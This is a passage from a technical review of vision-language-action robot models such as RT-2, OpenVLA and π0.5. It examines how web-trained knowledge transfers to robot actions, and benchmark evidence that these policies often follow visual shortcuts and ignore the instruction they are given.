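P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(N, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(N−j), summed over j from k to N

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j trials succeed.

In the five Taylor Swift trials, a robot choosing at random among the three options would succeed at least twice 54 percent of the time, so OpenVLA's two successes are not evidence either way about whether it can recognise her. RT-2-X's three successes are only a little more informative, because the random robot would succeed at least three times 21 percent of the time.

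RT-2's own test had more trials per category, but Brohan and colleagues do not state n, the number of candidates in each scene. They name three celebrities and picture some of the scenes. The table gives the probability that a robot choosing at random would do at least as well as the PaLI-X version, under three assumptions about n.

| Result of RT-2 (PaLI-X) | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 5 candidates |
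|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and numerals: 14 of 15 | 0.05% | 0.0002% | below 0.0001% |
| Colours and languages: 23 of 40 | 21% | 0.1% | below 0.0001% |
| Logos: 13 of 25 | 50% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Celebrities: 8 of 15 | 50% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Numbers and sums: 5 of 20 | 99% | 85% | 37% |

The result for letters and numerals is convincing whatever the scene looked like. RT-2 can evidently find a written X when told to, and it did not learn that from the robot data. But for numbers and sums, a score of 5 out of 20 does not look better than guessing under any of the three assumptions.

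The results for celebrities fall in between. With three photos on the table, random choice would do at least as well about 9 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive at best, though it would be strong evidence with five photos. Adding the trials that describe people by appearance gives 16 successes out of 30, which random choice among three photos would match or beat about 2 percent of the time. It is therefore fairly likely that RT-2 can pick out a person from a name or a description, although the evidence for names alone is thin. A fixed preference for one photo doesn't explain the celebrity result, because it would produce only 5 successes in the 15 trials.

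The perfectly moving robot is a stricter standard than it may appear, because a real robot sometimes drops the can. RT-1 succeeded in only 3 of the 15 celebrity trials, fewer than the 5 that a perfectly moving robot would average by choosing at random among three photos. But the formula can overstate the evidence, because it treats each trial as independent. Repeated runs of one instruction in nearly the same scene will tend to succeed or fail together, so fifteen trials contain less information than the formula assumes.

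The same arithmetic shows how many trials a convincing test needs. Suppose a policy reaches the right one of three photos 60 percent of the time, and a result counts as convincing if the random robot would do at least as well less than 5 percent of the time. With five trials, the policy needs at least four successes, which it gets in only about a third of such tests. With fifteen trials, it needs at least nine and gets them 61 percent of the time. With thirty, it needs at least fifteen and gets them about 90 percent of the time. Five runs per task are enough to find a large difference across many tasks, as in RT-2's overall comparison with RT-1, but usually too few to establish whether a robot understands one particular word.

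### Google's later robots

Google's later accounts also include single trials. *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025) describes how Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, and her team tested a two-armed ALOHA robot shortly before the company announced the models. They asked it to do things it had not done before with objects it had not seen. When told to "slam dunk the ball" with a toy that was new to it, the robot succeeded on the first try.

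The "slam dunk" instruction differs from the extinct animal one because its unusual words name an action, not an object. The movement may be less new to the robot than the phrase, since a robot can dunk a toy ball by carrying it to the hoop and letting go, which is close to placing an object in a container. The harder part is knowing that "slam dunk" means this. A first-try success rules out the team having kept trying until the robot got it right, but it doesn't show how often the robot would succeed with other instructions of the same kind. The success rate expected by chance is also harder to define than for three toys on a table. A ball and a hoop suggest one action much more strongly than any other, so a robot might dunk the ball after hearing a quite different sentence.

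Google DeepMind says *Gemini Robotics 2* can control entire humanoid robots "from feet to fingertips", operate complex humanoid hands, and have different types of robots work together on one job. These abilities would remove some of RT-2's limits on movement. They also give a robot more ways to carry out a misunderstood instruction, since a humanoid that can walk, bend and reach has many more possible targets than an arm in front of three photographs.

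## How training carries word meanings from the web into robot actions

RT-2 can carry a can to a written X, although no robot recording in its training data used a letter as a destination. The usual explanation has three steps.

1. Web training links phrases to parts of images. To answer questions about a picture of a card with an X on it, a VLM needs internal states (the lists of numbers that its layers pass to one another) that connect the text "X" to the right region of the picture.
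2. Robot training links such states to movements. Hundreds of RT-1's instructions have the form "move pepsi can near rxbar blueberry". The destination varies, but the movement keeps the same general shape. A network can fit all of these demonstrations with one rule: carry the first object towards the region that the second phrase picks out.
3. A new phrase reuses the movement. "X" produces the same kind of state as "rxbar blueberry", only for a different region, and the later layers turn it into a movement in the same way.

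The three steps are an inference from the robot's behaviour, since Brohan and colleagues measured success rates and not internal states.

If the explanation is right, new nouns and relations should work whenever the VLM can link them to a region of the image. New motions should fail because the robot data contains no such movement to reuse, and long chains of inference should fail too. For example, the basic version of RT-2 has to compute "the sum of two plus one" internally because it can't output the intermediate answer, 3, before acting.

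Most of RT-2's known failures, such as wiping with a towel and reasoning in several stages, fit these predictions. Its difficulty with grasping objects by the handle is harder to explain. A VLM can probably find a handle in a photograph, so the first step should work. But RT-1's instructions name whole objects, and robot training may never have linked a phrase for part of an object to a grasp at that part. If so, a new phrase transfers only if it plays the same role as some phrase in the robot data, and not every new noun will work.

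The RT-2 variant that writes a plan before acting provides another test of this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned the PaLM-E version for a few hundred steps on data with an added line of text, such as "Plan: pick rxbar chocolate" after the instruction "I'm hungry." The plan restates a new kind of request in a form that the robot data already contains. If the explanation is right, this should help with indirect requests. The researchers did observe that the variant could handle more sophisticated commands, but they report examples and no success rates.

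### Removing or replacing the web training

Brohan and colleagues also trained the PaLI-X version of RT-2 in several ways. "Fine-tuning" in the table means training the VLM further on robot data only.

| Parameters | Training | New objects, easy / hard | New backgrounds, easy / hard | New rooms, easy / hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | From scratch | 0% / 10% | 46% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 9% |
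| 5 billion | Fine-tuning | 24% / 38% | 79% / 50% | 36% / 23% | 42% |
| 5 billion | Co-fine-tuning | 60% / 38% | 67% / 29% | 44% / 24% | 44% |
| 55 billion | Fine-tuning | 60% / 62% | 75% / 38% | 57% / 19% | 52% |
| 55 billion | Co-fine-tuning | 70% / 62% | 96% / 48% | 63% / 35% | 63% |

Pretraining makes by far the largest difference, raising the average from 9% to 42%. That gap probably overstates the contribution of web knowledge, because RT-1, a far smaller network without a VLM, averaged 32% in the same six conditions. A 5-billion-parameter network that starts from random weights may have too few demonstrations to learn from. The researchers left familiar instructions out of this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the model trained from scratch could follow even those.

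The benefit of keeping web data in the mixture is less consistent. At 5 billion parameters, co-fine-tuning raised the average by only two points. Performance improved greatly on easy new objects but got worse on new backgrounds. At 55 billion parameters, the average rose by 11 points and no condition got worse.

All six conditions involve new objects, backgrounds or rooms. The ablation did not include the 38 instructions about symbols, reasoning and people, so it does not show how much RT-2's success with letters and celebrities depends on co-fine-tuning.

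*OpenVLA* gives a more targeted comparison of VLMs because it kept the robot data the same. LLaVA's 35-point lead over IDEFICS-1 appeared only in the five tasks with several objects. This would be expected if the VLM supplies the link from phrase to region, since a better VLM should help most when the phrase has to pick out one object among several.

Prismatic, the VLM the team chose, scored roughly 10 points higher than LLaVA on both kinds of task. Because it also led on tasks with a single object, the lead probably has less to do with understanding words. The team attributes the lead to better spatial reasoning from Prismatic's two image encoders. These were small development experiments on BridgeData V2 alone, and all five language tasks used the same sink environment.

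### How robot training can weaken the link

VLM developers often freeze the image encoder while training the rest of the network because this tends to give better results. The *OpenVLA* team thought freezing might also preserve what the encoder had learned from the web, but found that fine-tuning it was crucial for good robot performance. They suspect the pretrained encoder captures too little spatial detail for precise control. Robot training therefore has to change some of the weights that hold the web knowledge.

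Another problem is that a robot demonstration may have hundreds of camera frames, each with its own action, but only one instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that a policy trained on such data can predict most actions from the images and largely ignore the instruction.

Their argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(l | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction l that remains once the image o is known, and H(a | o) is the same for the action a. Knowing the sentence as well as the image reduces uncertainty about the action by

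H(a | o) − H(a | o, l) = H(l | o) − H(l | o, a) ≤ H(l | o)

The instruction can't improve the prediction by more than H(l | o), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If the instruction can nearly always be inferred from the image, this limit is close to zero, so reading the instruction adds almost nothing.

Suppose 99 of every 100 frames of a certain kind of scene have the same instruction, and the remaining frame has another. H(l | o) is then about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the two instructions were equally common. In that scene, the best policy that ignores the instruction has a behaviour-cloning loss at most 0.08 bits higher than the best policy that uses it. Xu and colleagues give the example that when a drawer is visible, the instruction is very likely to be about opening or closing it.

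Pairing a thousand frames with one sentence does little harm if the same table appears elsewhere in the data with a different sentence, because the model then can't infer the instruction from the image alone. The BridgeData V2 sink recordings are a problem because the gripper's starting position already reveals the target.

The inequality shows that a policy can ignore the sentence with little penalty, but not that training produces a policy that ignores it. To argue that it does, Xu and colleagues assume that gradient descent favours the simpler solution. They also cite benchmarks in which policies do well on trained instructions but fail on new objects, skills and combinations, as if they treated each sentence only as a label for a trained task.

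### Shielding the VLM from the action expert

An action expert adds a difficulty because it usually starts from random weights. Early in training its predictions are poor, and the resulting weight adjustments, called gradients, flow back through the expert into the VLM. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess et al., 2025) reports that adding an expert in this way "significantly harms both training speed and knowledge transfer". *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a model for laboratory robots, similarly reports that the VLM's internal states became less reliable when it trained directly on the action expert's loss. The paper links this kind of training to poorer instruction following and recognition of rare instruments.

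The remedy that Driess and colleagues propose is knowledge insulation. It places a stop-gradient operator, sg, between the VLM and the expert. *FineART* (2026), a paper on a two-armed robot that uses the same method, defines it by two properties:

sg(x) = x and ∂sg(x)/∂x = 0

The expert receives the VLM's internal states unchanged, but the expert's errors cannot alter the weights that produced those states. Meanwhile, the VLM learns to predict actions as text tokens, much as RT-2 does. Driess and colleagues consider this token prediction essential because without it the VLM would receive no training signal from the robot's actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents insulation as a remedy for a general problem with attaching untrained experts. π0.7 also uses insulation.

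Insulation protects the VLM's knowledge, but the action expert still has to use it. The VLM sets an upper limit on how well the model connects words to objects, and an expert that has learned to act on the visual part of the VLM's internal states can fall well short of that limit. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines π0.5, the successor to π0, and GR00T N1.7, whose action experts, like π0's, depend on the VLM for the instruction. Given this possible shortfall, the paper's conclusion that the VLM entirely determines how well the model connects words to objects is too strong.

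### Training the action expert before it sees any language

Xu and colleagues believe that this is the main problem, and that noisy gradients are a consequence of it. They start from a form of Bayes' rule,

π(a | o, l) ∝ π^p(a | o) · L(l | o, a)

in which π^p(a | o) gives the probability of each action from the image alone, and L(l | o, a) is the probability of the instruction given the image and the action. If a can and a sponge are on the table, π^p should allow for reaching towards either, and the instruction then makes one of them more probable.

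The APT method trains in two stages. In the first, the action expert learns from images and actions without the instruction, while the VLM stays frozen. In the second, the expert grows from 10 to 20 attention layers and receives the language tokens, and training continues on the full data. Adjustable gates control how much each VLM layer contributes, so that the new input does not abruptly overwrite the movements learned in the first stage.

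To stop a policy from ignoring instructions, Xu and colleagues first train it without any. They reason that once the expert has learned what it can from images, it can reduce its loss further only by using language. But their inequality limits that further reduction to H(l | o), which they assume is small. The theory therefore gives a weak reason to expect the method to work, and most of the support comes from experiments.

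The most informative of these is a simulated pick-and-place test with four objects per scene, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. The models in the first four rows have the same design and were given no web data during robot training.

| Training | Seen objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM and expert together | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
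| Gradients to the VLM stopped | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Expert pretrained, gradients stopped | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Expert pretrained, then VLM and expert together | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |
| π0.5, for comparison | 84% | 70% | 86% | 50% |

Pretraining the expert raised the success rate on new objects by 16 points when gradients were stopped and by 28 points when they were not. Stopping gradients alone barely helped with new objects, and it did considerably worse than ordinary training with new containers. Xu and colleagues conclude that stopping gradients is neither sufficient nor necessary.

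This test gives good evidence that stopping gradients is not necessary, but weaker evidence that it is not sufficient. The rows with stopped gradients are also the ones in which the researchers did not fine-tune the VLM, whereas Driess and colleagues recommend stopping gradients only if the VLM learns to predict actions itself. π0.5 follows that recommendation and also trains on web data. It did better on new objects than either variant without a pretrained expert, but it differs from them in many other ways.

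LIBERO-PRO is a harder test in which the instruction names a different object in the same scene. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time in each of the four task groups. The best version of APT succeeded 62% of the time in the group based on spatial relations, but only 12% to 20% of the time in the other three.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned APT and π0.5 on a physical arm with 30 demonstrations per task. In the basic pick-and-place task, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 trials with new objects and π0.5 in 36 of 80. With familiar objects, APT succeeded in 29 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 27 of 30. The 80 trials used only two new target objects, so they are weak evidence about new nouns in general. The two models also have different VLMs, pretraining data and ways of representing actions, any of which could have contributed to the gap.

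Some of the errors look like failures of word meaning. In a more cluttered task, π0.5 often chose the wrong object when colours were similar, such as mistaking an eggplant for grapes. Both models handled a changed verb or noun well when all the objects were familiar. But when a single prompt contained two tasks to do in a row, π0.5 nearly always failed, usually by trying to put everything into the box mentioned in the first task.

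### Which additional training data helps

Another approach is to give the network more varied data during robot training. The largest controlled comparison is *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), by Lin, Arora and colleagues, mostly at Toyota Research Institute. They trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real episodes. Each policy combined a 3-billion-parameter VLM with an action expert. The baseline learned only from 523 hours of demonstrations on the target robot, covering 403 tasks.

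The researchers added five kinds of data to this baseline, for a total of about 4,000 hours of robot and human recordings and 50 million image-text examples. Some policies trained on everything at once, while others used the additional data in a first phase, then trained on the target robot's actions in a second, with or without the additional data.

The simulated tests had 13 familiar and 8 new tasks, with 50 episodes per task. Some of the new tasks depended on meaning, such as identifying "red food" or telling fruits from vegetables. For the real tests, a two-armed robot faced six to eight objects on a table and had to pick up one and put it in, on or next to another. The instructions came in three forms:

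- Instructions with familiar objects followed the same template as training.
- Reworded instructions referred to the same objects differently, for instance calling pens "writing tools" or a brush "the handle with soft bristles".
- Instructions with new objects named things that were absent from the target robot's data.

Each policy ran 45 trials of each form. The score was the average share of the task that the robot completed, so a robot that picked up the right object and then dropped it could still earn credit.

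| Additional data | Effect on new tasks and instructions | When it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Images with text about objects and spatial relations | Clear improvement | Both phases |
| Detailed descriptions of the robot's own recordings | Clear improvement, larger when a VLM wrote them than when a script did | First phase |
| Recordings from other robots | Clear improvement | Mainly first phase |
| VLM-written descriptions of human videos | Clear improvement | Both phases |
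| Movement codes inferred from videos | No lasting improvement | First phase, if robot data was scarce |
| FAST tokens, a detailed text-like code for robot actions | No improvement, and worse results on new tasks | Neither phase |
| VQ-VAE tokens, a more compact code for robot actions | Marginal gain on new tasks, slightly worse when the scene's appearance changed | No reliable benefit |

The last three rows rest on simulation, because the researchers took only the data that had helped there on to the real instruction tests.

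The results support the explanation of transfer. Training on robot data alone eroded the VLM's ability to connect images and language, while the most useful additions, all images or videos with varied text, preserved it. Continuing with image-text data in the second phase helped most with new objects, as expected if it keeps the network from forgetting what words refer to. Descriptions of the robot's own recordings did not help further in the second phase, perhaps because the network had already seen those scenes and movements.

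None of the additions made a statistically significant difference to performance on familiar tasks. RT-2 and RT-1 also differed mainly on new instructions. A team that tests its robot only on familiar tasks could therefore lose much of the VLM's web knowledge without noticing.

Combining all the effective data gave the best policy. It succeeded in 72.6% of simulated trials on new tasks and completed an average of 69.4% of the real tasks. Lin and colleagues describe these as improvements of 36.4% and 45.3% over the baseline, but don't make clear whether they mean percentage points. The baseline scored about 36% and 24% if they do, or about 53% and 48% if the improvements are relative.

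Word meanings account for only part of the gain. When the researchers fine-tuned the combined policy on three long tasks, with 200 demonstrations each, it completed 90.2% of the work on average and beat a fine-tuned baseline by 22.8%. The baseline failed mostly because of imprecise movements, such as misaligning a bottle cap. Recordings from other robots may have contributed to the improvement. They may also have included some of the objects that count as new in the instruction tests, since "new" meant only that an object was absent from the target robot's data.

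The FAST result is hard to reconcile with knowledge insulation, which relies on action tokens to train the VLM. Lin and colleagues suggest that such a detailed code pushes the VLM towards exact movements and away from general features. They also found that FAST did better with recordings from more robots, so it might help with much larger datasets. Their training objective adds the token loss to the action expert's loss, whereas insulation uses the tokens to replace the expert's gradients. The result therefore casts doubt on whether action tokens generally help transfer, but it doesn't show that insulation fails.

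Lin and colleagues did not separate the image-text data by type, so it isn't clear whether captions, questions or spatial exercises helped most. All their policies learned by imitation.

### Rewording instructions and rewarding success

An easier way to add variety is to have a language model write more instructions for existing recordings. Shin (2026) tried this in *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA*, using OpenVLA and 100 recordings from BridgeData V2 that had no human-written instructions. The language model received the first, middle and last frames of each recording and wrote five candidate instructions. Shin selected some of these by hand and paired them randomly with the recordings during fine-tuning.

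The test compared predicted actions with recorded ones and involved no robot trials. The share of predictions in exactly the right bin fell from 6.62% to 5.09%, while the share within five bins rose from 40.76% to 42.47%. Shin interprets this as greater robustness, but a gain of less than two percentage points on such a small dataset is very weak evidence.

The sentences are also a problem. One example, "In order to pick up the object, the robot should", is unfinished and does not identify any object. If many recordings share sentences like this, training gives the network little basis for connecting the words with a particular movement. The descriptions that Lin and colleagues added to their robot's recordings are much better evidence that additional language can help, particularly because the more varied descriptions written by a VLM helped more than the scripted ones.

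Reinforcement learning changes the training objective instead of the data. The policy tries actions, and training raises the probability of those that lead to more reward than expected. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, applied reinforcement learning to OpenVLA with a simulated WidowX arm. The policy received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it successfully, so success affected training directly, unlike in behaviour cloning.

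For comparison, the researchers also trained OpenVLA on up to 64,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, but its performance stopped improving at about 16,000. The policy trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as the one trained on demonstrations under training conditions, and 42.6% better with unseen objects and tables. Its advantage was largest when the researchers changed starting positions or moved the object during an episode. It had a smaller advantage with new objects, containers and wordings, and no clear advantage when appearance changed.

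The improvement with new objects may have little to do with word meanings. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy learned through trial and error to grasp in a way that depends less on the type of object. In one example, the policy trained on demonstrations kept trying to grasp an unfamiliar object it was already holding, while the policy trained by trial and error lifted the object and finished the task.

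The training task also seems to have given the policy little incentive to use the noun in the instruction. Choosing between two objects was one of the new test conditions, which suggests that training scenes had only one object to pick up. In such a scene, a policy earns the full reward by grasping whatever is there. The policy did better than its rival when choosing between two unfamiliar objects, but better grasping could explain some or all of that. Liu and colleagues tested only pick-and-place tasks in simulation, so the results don't show whether rewards would strengthen the link between words and objects on a real, crowded table.

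## When the scene decides the goal and the instruction does not

A robot told to put a carrot on a plate can fail by dropping the carrot or by putting a spoon on the plate instead. Both trials count as failures in a success rate. More practice at grasping might fix the first, because the robot moved badly. In the second, the robot moved well but pursued a goal it wasn't given, so better grasping would only make it place the spoon more reliably.

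### The right object and a failed movement

*From Intention to Execution* separates these failures with INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks based on the BridgeData V2 recordings. Each model attempts each task 72 times. The paper counts a model's intention as correct if the gripper comes within a small radius of the target object at any moment in the episode. It also reports how often the gripper grasps that object and how often the robot finishes the task.

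| Model | Correct intention | Correct grasp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned on BridgeData V2 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| π0's design without its robot pretraining, trained on BridgeData V2 | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma, a VLA co-trained on images and text | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base, which has no VLM | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

The fine-tuned π0 approached the right object in 84.5% of trials but finished the task in only 30.4%, so nearly two thirds of the trials that began correctly failed. Many of these failures look like poor motor control. A carrot requires the same grasp whether it goes on a plate or a wheel, yet changing only the destination sometimes changed the grasp success rate by as much as 40%. The models also generally grasped a Coke can, which is absent from BridgeData V2, more reliably than a carrot, which is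 common there.

However, a correct intention doesn't always show that the model understood the instruction. Many of the scenes contain only an object to move and a place to put it, so an arm that always goes for the movable object will have a correct intention without using the instruction. Scenes with more objects are more informative. The fine-tuned π0 had a correct intention in 89.5% of trials with instructions that require common sense, such as "put rabbit's favorite vegetable on the plate", but in 38.9% when the researchers added distracting objects, such as a toy rabbit and an eggplant. All four VLAs often moved the wrong object when the instruction was about orange juice and there was an orange on the table.

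π0's VLM, PaliGemma, showed considerable understanding when the researchers asked it about such instructions and objects before any robot training. The knowledge was therefore available at the start, and either robot training weakened it or the finished policy did not use it.

### Passing LIBERO without an instruction

Much of the evidence that VLAs move competently towards the wrong goal comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves household objects around a tabletop. Researchers usually fine-tune a VLA on demonstrations of 40 LIBERO tasks and then test it on the same 40. The tasks form four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Objects shift only slightly between episodes, within regions 2 to 5 cm wide according to *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026). The best models now succeed in well over 90% of trials.

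In three of the suites, almost every arrangement of objects goes with a single task. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this with scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task that remains once the starting scene is known. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, this is

H = Σ (K_s / K) · log₂ K_s

where K_s is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. The four LIBERO suites together have a scene entropy of 0.88 bits. The ten Goal tasks share one scene and so contribute (10/40) · log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits. That leaves only 0.05 bits for the other thirty tasks. By the inequality that Xu and colleagues use, a policy trained on those thirty can gain almost nothing from the instruction.

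*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three fine-tuned models with and without the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of continuous movement instead of binned actions.

| Model and input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
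| OpenVLA-OFT, images only | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0.5, with instruction | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| π0.5, images only | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |
| π0, with instruction | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| π0, images only | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |

Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT scored only 0.2 points lower on LIBERO's Object suite. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 both fell to about 10%, the score a policy would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. These two models can therefore do most of LIBERO by recognising the scene, but they fail where the scene doesn't reveal the task.

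This behaviour relies on a visual shortcut, which *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines as a visual feature that correlates with the task and that the policy uses in place of the instruction. Doing the usual task is a fault only if someone has asked for a different one. Without an instruction, a person in a familiar kitchen might also guess that the usual task was wanted.

### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

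To test this, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 counterfactual instructions. Each asks for a task that is feasible in a LIBERO scene but differs from the task paired with that scene in fine-tuning. Some name objects that were only background in training, some name objects absent from the fine-tuning data, and others require several steps. The researchers ran each task 50 times and recorded how often the robot followed the new instruction and how often it did the training task instead.

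| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the instructed task | Touched the old training object | Completed the old training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

π0.5 completed the old task more than four times as often as the one in the instruction. Poor motor control cannot explain this, because the arm carried out a whole task successfully. It explains only part of the failure on the new tasks, such as the gap between π0.5's grounding rate of 30.8% and its success rate of 13.2%.

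The averages combine suites with very different results. π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials in the suite based on LIBERO's Spatial scenes, but in 6.0% of trials in the suite based on the Object scenes.

Fang and colleagues then removed the old training object from the Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and the success rate from 20.0% to 40.0%. They conclude that the training object had been attracting the arm. With one object fewer on the table, though, even an arm that moved at random would touch the named object more often, so the rise overstates the attraction. The rate at which models completed the old task is stronger evidence. Even without the training object, OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in only 31.9% of trials.

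The same thing happened on a physical arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of π0.5 already trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings. They used 20 demonstrations of one main task in each scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. One scene had three identical white cups, and the main task was to pick up the middle one. The robot went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to pick up the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to pick up the right one.

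The error also took another form in longer tasks. After training on "put the apple on the tray and then put the banana on the tray", the robot often moved the apple first when told to start with the banana. When told to move only the apple, it frequently moved the banana as well.

### How a scene can outweigh an instruction

Fang and colleagues describe the shortcut with the form of Bayes' rule that Xu and colleagues also use:

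P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

The first factor is the scene's pull, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action.

In an invented example, a bowl and a mug sit on a table, and the arm reached for the bowl in 98 of 100 demonstrations there. When a person says "pick up the mug", the policy treats those words as 20 times more likely to go with a reach for the mug than with a reach for the bowl.

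| Action | P(a \| o) | P(l \| a, o) | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the bowl | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.0294 | 71% |
| Reach for the mug | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 | 29% |

The instruction lowers the probability of reaching for the bowl from 98% to 71%. The arm still usually reaches for the bowl because the scene favours it by 49 to 1, while the words favour the mug by only 20 to 1. If the demonstrations had been evenly split between the two objects, the same words would have sent the arm to the mug 95% of the time. A policy that usually goes to the wrong object may therefore still be responding to the meaning of the words. Fang and colleagues also propose counterfactual action guidance, which amplifies the instruction's effect on the action.

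The formula holds for any policy, so it isn't evidence that a particular policy takes a shortcut. It also doesn't explain where the ratio of 20 to 1 comes from. If nobody said "pick up the mug" at this table during training, that sentence has zero probability in the data with either action. The ratio then depends on how the network generalises from other tables and the web.

### Instructions that work as labels for places

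Hou and Zhao's LangGap benchmark keeps the tabletop the same and changes the instruction. Its 59 new tasks use LIBERO scenes, and the researchers checked in the simulator that the robot can physically do each one, so an unfamiliar scene or an impossible request can't explain the failures. π0.5's success rate fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones.

Changes to the destination were the hardest. In 13 tasks, the arm had to move the usual object to a new place, such as the stove instead of the plate, and π0.5 failed in all 260 trials. Hou and Zhao conclude that the model almost completely ignores the words for the target location. That is plausible, but they report only success rates, which don't distinguish a bowl dropped on the way to the stove from a bowl placed on the old plate.

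When the instruction named a different object to pick up, π0.5 succeeded in 29.3% of trials. Rates on individual tasks ranged from 0% to 80%, which suggests the model has learned to act on some nouns in some scenes and not on others.

The picking study by Emukpere and colleagues rules out several further explanations. Each instruction tells a simulated arm to grasp an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug or a marker. Every instruction requires the same kind of movement. All five objects can be on the table at once, so the image alone does not show which one to grasp.

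For the main test, the researchers divided the table into five regions. Each object appeared in three of them during training and in the other two during the test. The training data for SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, therefore included every word, object and region in the test, but not these pairings of object and region.

| Result | Trained pairings | New pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5 cm of the named object | 100% | 2% |
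| Grasped any object | 57% | 31% |
| Held the named object at the end | 44% | 0% |

An arm that ignored the instruction and went to a random region would end near the named object about 20% of the time. SmolVLA's arm ended there in only 2% of trials, so the instruction probably influenced the movement by sending the arm towards places where that object had been in training. The model must also have used the images, because it found the right one of three regions when the pairing was familiar. Unfamiliar words or a lack of alternatives in the scene cannot explain the result. However, the result comes from one small model, which held the right object in fewer than half of the trials even with familiar pairings.

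*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in larger models. They fine-tuned or obtained six VLAs for LIBERO and recorded where the gripper first closed in five tasks from the Object suite. When the requested object traded places with another object, five models almost always went to the requested object's original position. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 trials.

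The swap alone can't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old place, because either could have. So Zhang and colleagues left the scene as it was in training and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still sent the arm to the scene's usual target. π0, π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs action tokens) and, in most trials, π0.5 sent it to the place where the newly named object had been in its own training task.

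Zhang and colleagues call this second pattern an instruction shortcut. The instruction affects the action, but it works as a label for a remembered place rather than a description of something in view. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related error in a coffee-making task, where the word "red" could trigger a learned downward movement regardless of where the red object was. π0's poor score on LIBERO without an instruction therefore isn't good evidence that it understands the instructions it normally receives, because it may need them only to select a memorised movement.

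The finding about π0.5 seems to conflict with LIBERO-CF, where the same model mostly carried out the scene's old task. One possible reason is that the instructions in LIBERO-CF often name objects that were in the background or absent during fine-tuning. The model has not learned a location for such an object, so it may default to the task it learned for that scene. This can't be the whole explanation if π0.5 also defaults to the old task when the named object was a target elsewhere in training. Neither paper tests the two cases side by side.

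### Why RT-2 and OpenVLA did better

These failures are hard to reconcile with RT-2's success with letters and numerals. A vision shortcut also can't explain how well OpenVLA did when researchers alternated between two instructions in the same sink. Yet OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same VLM and robot pretraining, touched the named object in only 4.7% of LIBERO-CF trials, so the VLM alone can't explain the difference. The two models differ in their fine-tuning and in how they output actions. Their tests also used different objects and tasks, and one was run on a real robot while the other was simulated.

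One possible explanation is narrow fine-tuning, in which further training on a few tasks makes a broadly trained model lose some of its earlier abilities. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) tested this on a policy that had learned 117 LIBERO tasks. Fine-tuning the policy on one more task improved its performance on that task but made it steadily worse at a sample of 20 earlier ones. The experiment shows that the policy lost abilities, but not that it stopped using the instruction.

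*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on demonstrations of picking up objects mostly restored a VLA's fine control on a new robot. But the robot then took a green cube when told to take the purple one, and its success rate at placing objects fell to 0%.

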